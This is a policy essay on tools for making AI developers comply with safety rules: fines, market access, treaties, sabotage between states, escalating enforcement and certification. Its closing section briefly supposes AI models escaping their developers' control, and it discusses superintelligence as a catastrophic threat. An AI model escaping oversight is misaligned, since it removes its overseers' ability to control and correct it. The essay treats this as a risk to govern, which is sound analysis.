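Four of the sites with unpaid fines have blocked British visitors and three are still running unchanged, according to an account of Ofcom's October testimony quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Blocking achieves much of Ofcom's aim, which is to protect people in Britain from what they might see online. It would do much less against a dangerous AI model, because if the model helped someone make a biological weapon, the disease could reach Britain even if the developer had no British customers.

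### The American government's support for X

Large technology companies usually have assets in Europe, so a regulator can expect to collect fines from them eventually. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Ireland's privacy regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million so far, because a court must confirm a fine before the company has to pay. The delay weakens the fines' deterrent effect.

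X, Elon Musk's social network, has European users and an Irish subsidiary. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission considered it deceptive that X sold blue "verified" badges without checking who the buyers were. It also found that X's advertising was not transparent enough, as The News International reported in *US seeks to join Elon Musk’s legal fight against €120m EU fine* (2026). X and Musk asked the EU's General Court to cancel the decision.

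The US government asked to join the case on X Corp's side on 24 September 2026. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission is trying to regulate American companies that aren't present in the EU. It also says the Commission ignored the separation between a company and its shareholders by holding Musk himself liable and considering his unrelated businesses. The department had already gone to court for another Musk company, xAI, in the dispute over its gas turbines.

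A Commission spokesperson called making such laws the EU's "sovereign right" and said the Commission was ready to defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court, which had not yet ruled. This is an ordinary way to resist a fine, unlike 4chan's.

The objection about jurisdiction is hard to reconcile with X's Irish company and European users, but the objection about Musk's other businesses is more serious. If all of a founder's companies count as one firm, a violation by one could lead to a fine based on their combined revenue. But if regulators can never look beyond the company that broke the rule, a founder could run his European AI business through a subsidiary with little revenue and few assets. The same question could arise under the AI Act, because its maximum fines also depend on worldwide turnover.

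The American government has also pressured European officials directly. Later in December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the Digital Services Act, and four other Europeans from entering the country. Congress is considering the GRANITE Act, which would let Americans sue foreign regulators that try to censor them, removing the immunity that protected Ofcom. An AI regulator with a strong legal case might still hesitate to fine an American developer if the likely response was a trade dispute.

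### Flags of convenience and port inspections

A developer could also look for a lenient home state. Shipowners have done this for about a century. A merchant ship is subject mainly to the laws of the country where its owner registers it, known as its flag state, and some countries will register almost anyone's ship for a fee. Critics call these registrations flags of convenience. Nearly half the world's merchant shipping, by carrying capacity, is now registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, although most of the owners are based elsewhere.

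In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker with an American owner, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports against international safety standards. Inspectors can hold a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and the member countries can ban repeat offenders from their ports. They also publish a ranking of flag states and inspect ships from poorly ranked ones more often, which gives registries a commercial reason to improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are now on the agreement's "white list" of better performers.

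Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied about 4,000 records of ships that Swedish authorities had inspected and found that inspectors reported 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. Some of that fall may only mean that inspectors had first chosen ships in unusually bad condition. Cariou and Wolff (2011) also found that ships with poor inspection results were more likely to change flag afterwards, so some owners looked for another lenient registry.

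Port inspections work because a ship has to enter a port to make money, but they do little about ships that avoid strict ports. Many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil to Asia under obscure or false flags never call at European ports, so inspectors there can't detain them.

European regulators have leverage over an AI developer that sells to European customers, but they lack this leverage over a model that a developer keeps for internal use, even if it is the developer's most dangerous one. A frontier developer can't change countries as easily as a ship can change flags, because a large data centre takes a long time to build. But it could move its weights and senior staff within days and rent chips in a country with little oversight. The "network states" that some backers of AI successionism want could offer AI developers the kind of lax regulation that flags of convenience offer shipowners.

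### Models that anyone can copy

Open weights make the developer's location matter much less, because other people can run the model anywhere. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. About a week later someone posted a link to them on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already shared them widely. Meta has plenty of assets and is subject to American courts, but no court order to Meta could have brought the copies back.

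To stop the use of a model with published weights, a regulator has to deal with its users one at a time. It can find large companies and cloud providers, but not everyone who runs a copy on a private computer. A defiant firm can also publish the weights quickly if it hears that officials are coming to seize its model, so officials have a reason to secure the weights before they announce a penalty.

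American businesses already depend on models whose developers American regulators can hardly reach. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. The chairs found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

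The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and develop American open models as alternatives. The restrictions would apply to users whom the United States can punish, so they could influence a contractor but not a criminal group. The report is about dependence on China and isn't evidence that Chinese developers reject human safety goals. But a developer that did reject them could also gain users by giving away a good model.

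Supporters of open weights argue that outside researchers can study the models, small companies can afford them, and no single firm or government can switch them off. These benefits are substantial for most models, and the last would also protect users if a government abused its power to cut developers off. The usual reply is that rules should restrict only models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. This requires testing models before release, which only a cooperative developer or its home state can ensure.

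### Market access as a condition

Countries without a frontier developer can at least set conditions on access to their markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes these countries as governing models built elsewhere by companies they "cannot license or tax". Only 22% of the relevant provisions the paper found in 20 jurisdictions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required a developer to evaluate its model.

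The pressure a country can apply depends on how much the developer earns there. If the hypothetical developer gets 20% of its $50 billion revenue from the EU, exclusion would cost it up to $10 billion in sales a year, nearly seven times the EU's maximum fine. A country that provides 1% of the developer's revenue could threaten only $500 million in sales a year, about what the developer saves by skipping one safety test. Small countries would have more influence if they acted together, as European ports do.

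Schwab and colleagues discuss two objections to this strategy. Anton Leicht argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that foreign rules won't bind an American government that wants to control its own AI industry. He thinks these countries should focus on how people use AI within their borders. Another researcher, Christoph, argues that strict European rules might not make a model safer, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra safety documents only for Europe.

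Iradukunda's answer to Christoph is that a developer that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models may follow it everywhere, because the code's safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market is expensive. This is persuasive for safeguards built in during training, but less so for filters added afterwards, which the developer can switch off country by country.

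Leicht's objection is harder to answer. A country that excludes the best models also hurts its own businesses, and the developer knows this. Even if the country carries out its threat, an ideologically opposed firm may accept the lost sales in order to continue.

### MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence

An agreement between the countries that host the developers would deal more directly with the problem of unwilling home states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, published a draft in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

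Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. They would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision, and people could keep using existing systems that were safe. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Because the members wouldn't trust one another, the draft relies heavily on verification. They would track AI chips from the factory onwards and move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. If each chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 hidden chips would need almost two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The roughly 5,300 chips in the smuggling case that American prosecutors described in December 2025 could do it in just over two days, so the system would have to be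 much better than current export controls at finding missing chips.

Each government would have to enforce the ban on its own developers. If a country let dangerous work continue, members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or there was no time for them, members could incapacitate the developer by sabotaging its work with cyberattacks, seizing its chips, or destroying its hardware by military force. Members could also take these measures against countries that never joined.

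The most obvious objection is that governments don't want such an agreement, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues admit. They hope a detailed draft will be useful if opinion changes, for instance after a serious accident.

Better training methods are another problem. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations could match today's runs of 10²⁶ in less than seven years. The research ban is meant to slow this, and members could lower the threshold. But a few people with a new idea are much harder to find than a data centre, and policing them would require intrusive surveillance of scientists. The draft's supporters thought it would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but they warned that further progress could weaken it, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

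Critics can also object that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might start the catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent. The agreement's supporters would answer that superintelligence is the greater danger and that a credible threat should rarely have to be carried out. How convincing their answer is depends mostly on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to kill everyone.

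### The threat of sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that countries could restrain one another without a treaty. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could use it to dominate them. Each country should therefore expect an attempt to seize control through AI to fail, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

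Sabotage could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a country could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, the building itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to rivals in advance, build data centres away from cities, and possibly agree to inspections so that nobody attacks by mistake.

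Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government may not know when a rival is close to superintelligence. It could miss a breakthrough that needs little computing power, or attack a harmless project after misreading the evidence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that large AI projects are hard to hide from foreign intelligence services and that deterrence can work without perfect information. Their reply is reasonable while the most capable models need enormous data centres, but it weakens as training gets cheaper.

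Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. A developer with backups could restart a spoiled training run within weeks, and an attack would achieve little if copies of the finished model were already stored elsewhere. Repeated attacks would give each side reasons to hide its work, protect its data centres and retaliate.

The threat is aimed at governments, so it affects a private developer mainly through its home state. A founder who wants AI to replace humanity may not care whether a foreign power attacks his country, but his government does, and it would have a strong reason to inspect his data centre and stop a dangerous training run before another country did. The threat could therefore motivate an unwilling home state to enforce safety rules where foreign fines had failed to. But if the government thought his model would help it defeat its rivals, it might protect the data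 centre instead.

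## Choosing and combining tools when a firm's motives are uncertain

A regulator usually has to choose a tool before it knows what kind of firm it faces. Suppose a developer refuses to run a required safety test. It may want to save money, deny that the government has any right to require the test, or intend to release the model whatever the test finds. A $1.5 billion fine might persuade the first kind of firm to comply, make the second more determined to refuse, and have no effect on the third. Cutting off the developer's chips would work better against the third, but it would be far too severe for a company that would have run the test after a call from the regulator.

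Trusting the wrong developer is a more serious mistake for a regulator than shutting one down needlessly. A developer that is shut down loses sales but can restart, whereas a dangerous model's weights may be on the internet before anyone discovers that the trust was misplaced.

### Responsive regulation

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin gently with every firm and get tougher only with those that don't respond. They pictured the options as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom, with the gentlest measures.

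| Rung, from the bottom up | What a regulator might do about a skipped safety test | Who would probably comply by then |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Ask what happened and agree on a date for the test | A firm that misunderstood the rule or lacked the skill to follow it |
| Warning letter | Set a deadline and name the penalty | A cautious calculating firm |
| Civil penalty | Fine the developer | A calculating firm, if the fine is large enough |
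| Criminal prosecution | Charge the company or its executives | A firm whose managers fear prison |
| Licence suspension | Stop the work until the developer runs the test | Any firm that can't operate without the licence |
| Licence revocation | Close the project for good | Nobody has to comply, if someone enforces the closure |

The regulator plays tit for tat. It cooperates while the firm cooperates, gets tougher when the firm cheats, and relaxes once the firm reforms. As it gets tougher, it also learns something about the firm's motives.

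Persuasion works better when a regulator can escalate to a severe sanction, because the firm can see where a refusal leads. But a regulator with only a severe sanction may be helpless, since no firm believes it will close a business over a late report. American state laws on frontier AI have the opposite weakness, because they provide for fines but create no licence that a regulator could revoke. A developer willing to pay the fines has little else to fear from these laws.

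John Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, matches virtuous firms with dialogue, rational firms with deterrence, and incompetent or irrational firms with incapacitation. An ideologically opposed firm fits none of these descriptions well, because it may be competent and rational in pursuing a goal that the law forbids. Incapacitation is still the right tool for it, because neither arguments nor fines are likely to change its behavior.

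The 1992 book mentions firms a little like this. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing-home owners who resented government instructions so much that they let the state put them out of business. He and Ayres thought such owners were too rare and too hard to identify in advance to justify treating everyone harshly. They still wanted the law to include incapacitating sanctions, because these firms could do the most damage.

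Braithwaite also argues that force looks more legitimate when the regulator has tried talking first. A defiant founder may not care, but a shutdown depends on judges, suppliers and the founder's own engineers, who may then be more willing to cooperate. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite also calls for involving third parties, because money can corrupt a regulator that deals with a firm alone. The NAACP has been such a third party in Mississippi, where the state regulator accepted that xAI's turbines needed no permit.

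### When there may be no second round

Tit for tat depends on the regulator and the firm meeting again. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that persuasion fails in a one-off encounter with a determined profit-seeker. A frontier developer deals with its regulator for years, but a single violation could do irreversible damage. Escalating through the pyramid also takes time. If the regulator allowed 30 days at each of the first five levels, it would revoke the licence after 150 days, but 11,600 modern chips can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

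Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, point out that a regulator may have to go straight to tougher enforcement measures when a risk is potentially catastrophic. John Braithwaite would normally begin with dialogue even if a nuclear plant's violations put thousands of lives at risk, though he allows exceptions for compelling reasons.

Some rough numbers show when an exception makes sense. Suppose a developer has skipped a test on a model it is already using. The regulator can stop all work on the model while it investigates, which costs the developer $500 million in sales, or it can write a letter asking for the test, which costs almost nothing. It thinks there is a 98% chance that the developer will run the test and fix any problem. Otherwise the developer will carry on regardless, with a one in 100 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected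 harm from relying on the letter is:

0.02 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $2 billion

That is four times the cost of stopping the work. If the worst outcome were $100 billion of harm, the expected harm would be only $20 million, and the regulator should write the letter.

This reasoning allows a very small suspicion to justify drastic action, and nobody can check whether 2% was the right estimate. A regulator that disliked a developer could always find a number that justified closing it. The regulator can reduce the conflict by separating stopping the work from punishing the developer. It could pause the work for a few days without accusing anyone, and then begin the conversation that Braithwaite recommends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did something similar when it shut the Peach Bottom plant before discussing the plant's management.

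Baldwin and Black describe another alternative, in which the regulator matches its response to the type of firm from the start instead of sending warning letters to firms that will ignore them. This makes sense when the regulator can easily tell which firms those are. But an AI regulator will often find it easier to judge whether an act is reversible than why the firm did it. For a late report, the regulator can start at the bottom of the pyramid. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that failed a test, the regulator should stop the release at once, even if the developer's motives are innocent.

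### Rising scrutiny under the Clean Air Act

Escalation seems very useful when violations are repeated and reversible. The best estimate comes from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), which studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies enforce air pollution law. The EPA labels the worst and most persistent offenders "high priority violators", who face more inspections and larger fines until they fix every outstanding violation.

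A working-paper version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), describes a Texas oil refinery that entered this status in 2011, after someone caused a leak by closing a valve that should have stayed open. The next year the refinery had a minor release much like earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. It left the status in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

The data cover about 108,000 plants between 2007 and 2013. Each quarter, inspectors visited 8% of compliant plants, 23% of ordinary violators and 40% of high priority violators. Average fines, counting the many plants that paid nothing, were $40 for compliant plants, $610 for ordinary violators and about $8,000 for high priority violators. Part of that increase reflects worse violations, which the study tries to adjust for.

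Blundell and colleagues then estimated the effect of fining all violators equally. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damages would rise by 164%. Keeping damages at their existing level would require 519% more in fines. Escalation works because it treats plants differently without the regulator having to know their costs. Plants that can fix a problem cheaply do so early, while those with higher costs wait until the pressure becomes worse than the repair.

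These figures come from simulations, and the model assumes that plants minimise their costs. It would be a good guide to how developers might respond to escalating penalties for late reports or missing documents. New York and Illinois already have a mild version of these penalties, tripling the maximum fine after a first violation. The model is a much weaker guide to a patient firm waiting to break one important rule, because the firm's clean record would keep scrutiny lowest just before the violation, when it is most needed.

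### Penalties that backfire

A fine can also increase the behaviour it punishes. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait when parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six centres, chosen at random, began charging parents 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for being at least ten minutes late. Late collections at those centres rose from an average of eight a week to 16 over the 12 weeks of the fine. Late collections remained high, at about 19 a week, after the centres dropped the fine. At the other four centres, without a fine, the average fell from ten to about eight.

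Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and can't rule out either. Parents may at first have tried not to be late because they didn't know how a centre would punish repeated lateness, which might have included expelling the child. They may then have taken the small fine as a sign that this was the worst a centre would do. Or parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the centre put a price on it.

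*Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) later tested the idea with a survey and found a less striking result: fines deterred people, and the effect disappeared once the fines ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' behavior in Haifa, but they are a reason not to treat the original result as a general law. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

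The first explanation applies easily to a large company because it doesn't involve guilt. A developer's lawyers know the maximum fine, but they will have to learn from the first few cases how willing the regulator is to use it. In Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward's study, fines deterred neighbouring paper mills, perhaps by showing them that the regulator was stricter than they had thought. If the European Commission's first fine under the AI Act were $5 million out of a possible $1.5 billion, developers might reasonably conclude that the regulator was more lenient than they had thought.

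In 1993, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed a different reason why punishment can backfire. His defiance theory holds that punishment provokes more offending when offenders think it unfair, have weak ties to whoever punishes them, feel that it condemns them as people, and refuse to feel ashamed. He drew on experiments that randomized whether American police arrested domestic-violence suspects. In Milwaukee, arrest seemed to reduce later violence by men with jobs and increase it among men without them. Sherman, Raymond Paternoster and two colleagues later found that arrested men who thought the police had treated them fairly were less likely to reoffend. Other tests of the theory have had mixed results.

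Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite found that compliance in Australian nursing homes improved after visits from inspectors who disapproved of violations but treated managers with respect, and fell after visits from inspectors who stigmatised managers. Tolerant inspectors didn't do well either.

Defiance theory probably matters most where one proud founder makes the decisions, because a large developer's managers may leave the whole dispute to lawyers, whereas a nursing-home manager meets the inspector in person. Fair procedures take little effort and may prevent some resistance, but they won't satisfy a founder who thinks no regulator has authority over him. Physical force is riskier. Braithwaite (2014), in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, accepts that violence at the top of the regulatory pyramid can be counterproductive, which is a reason to try cutting a data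 centre's power before sending in armed officers.

### A race in which rivals punish one another

Developers, as well as regulators, can punish an unsafe developer. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers punish each other, for instance by reporting a rival's misconduct or refusing to share knowledge with it.

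Two teams compete for a large prize, B. In each round a team can work safely, which costs money and takes time, or unsafely, which lets it move m times as fast. If both finish together, they split the prize. An unsafe winner has a probability D of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. The teams belong to a larger population whose members tend to copy whatever has earned others the most.

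When the prize is large enough, the smaller costs and earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe teams each expect B/2. Two unsafe teams finish m times as fast, so over the same period each can expect (1 − D)mB/2. The teams are therefore better off if everyone is safe when:

D > 1 − 1/m

But an unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − D)mB, and the safe team gets almost nothing. Adding up what each strategy earns against both kinds of rival, safety tends to spread only when:

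D > 1 − 1/(3m)

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, every team would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Han and colleagues model sanctions by adding safe teams that punish any unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher. If punishers can bring the rival to a standstill, safe behaviour gains the advantage throughout this range, even when a punisher loses as much speed as the rival does.

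When the risk is below 33%, sanctions that hurt the target a lot and the team imposing them only a little deter teams from taking risks they would be better off taking. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Safe teams can avoid it by rewarding one another with extra speed instead, but rewards usually reduce unsafe behaviour less. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the size of the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

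The model defines over-regulation using only the developers' payoffs. With a 30% chance of disaster, two unsafe teams earn 5% more than two safe ones, so stopping the unsafe teams counts as over-regulation. If the disaster also killed members of the public, the acceptable risk would be far lower.

A more useful result for enforcement is that the findings barely change if unsafe teams sometimes get caught and lose that round's earnings. Only speed matters much, because one round's earnings are small next to the prize, just as a $1.5 billion fine is small next to a trillion-dollar one. Slowing a team down partly incapacitates it, so delay can also hold back an ideologically opposed firm, though that firm would not copy safer rivals just because they earned more. Letting competitors impose the delay is dangerous because a developer might interfere with a rival just to get ahead. Han and colleagues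 acknowledge this risk, but their model includes only safe teams responding to unsafe ones.

### Who joins a voluntary scheme

A legislature could also try rewarding developers that accept oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Applying would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

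A developer that expected to pay $200 million a year in such cases would gladly spend $50 million on certification. One with few assets has less to protect, and a firm that doesn't mind bankruptcy gains almost nothing from certification. These developers most need oversight, but the scheme leaves them under ordinary liability law. An ideologically opposed firm might even join to reduce its exposure to lawsuits if it found a lenient certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to be lenient.

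He promises only "a modicum of order", not control over every developer. That is a reasonable aim while most frontier developers accept safety goals. Certification could also let officials spend more time on the firms outside the scheme. They shouldn't read much into a refusal to join, though, because it would be legal and might only mean that the certificate cost too much.

Ball also argues for regulating whole companies instead of individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and many thresholds based on the original training run would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from later training. Company-wide rules could cover research practices and models for internal use, so a developer couldn't avoid regulation by not releasing its most dangerous model or by training just below a threshold. But these rules would constrain an unwilling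 firm only if they were compulsory. Legislators would also have to stop a founder from moving the project and its staff to a new company too small to count as a frontier developer.

ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill on superintelligence, wants rules that nobody can opt out of. Phase 0, the first of three phases in its plan *A Narrow Path*, consists of laws and institutions that countries would introduce immediately to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues for a worldwide ban in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*.

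A ban applies to careful and hostile firms alike, so the regulator does not have to work out a developer's motives. Its main drawback is that it would also stop any developer that could build superintelligence safely, which would delay the benefits for everyone. Supporters reply that nobody yet knows how to build it safely, so there is no safe developer to exempt.

A ban also has to stop the firms that ignore it. An essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that governments can do this as long as building superintelligence takes an industrial process too large to hide, but that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If so, a ban will be easiest to enforce before most governments are convinced they need one.

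### Matching tools to firms

Enforcement tools can interfere with one another. Fines for reported escapes can discourage firms from monitoring for them, and announcing a penalty can prompt a defiant firm to publish its weights. When the possible harm is irreversible, it is therefore safer to pause the work and secure the weights first, then investigate, and leave any penalties until last.

The table below treats each kind of firm as if everyone in it agreed, but a penalty that does not deter a founder may still sway people he depends on.

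| Tool | Calculating firm | Defiant firm | Ideologically opposed firm | Main condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and warnings | Work if a credible penalty stands behind them | May win over staff, but seldom the leaders | Seldom work | Enough time to try something else |
| Fines | Work when the expected penalty exceeds the gain | May harden resistance | Fail if the leaders value the outcome more than the state can collect | A large fine and a good chance of collecting it |
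| Damages, insurance and deposits | Encourage care, up to the value of the firm's assets | The firm may refuse to insure or pay | Mostly raise the cost of the project | Money within reach before the harm happens |
| Audits, whistleblowers and chip records | Raise the expected penalty | Reveal the refusal, but perhaps not what lies behind it | Help if they reveal the project in time to stop it | Evidence that the firm doesn't control |
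| Personal penalties | Work if managers expect a conviction | May turn a founder into a martyr | Deter helpers more than the founder | People whom the courts can reach, and no expected pardon |
| Licences and orders to stop | Work if losing permission costs more than complying | Work only if others enforce them | Work only if others enforce them | A regulator willing to act before the work is finished |
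| Cutting off chips, cloud services and power | Works, often as a threat | Can stop the work without the firm's consent | Can stop or delay the work, but not recall a finished model | Few suppliers, and little stockpiled |
| Cross-border action | Works if the firm needs the market | The firm may ignore fines and accept a block | Needs the home state's help | A large market or a cooperative home state |
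| Opt-in certification | The firm joins if the protection is worth the cost | The firm probably stays out | The firm stays out or looks for a lenient certifier | A real cost to staying out |
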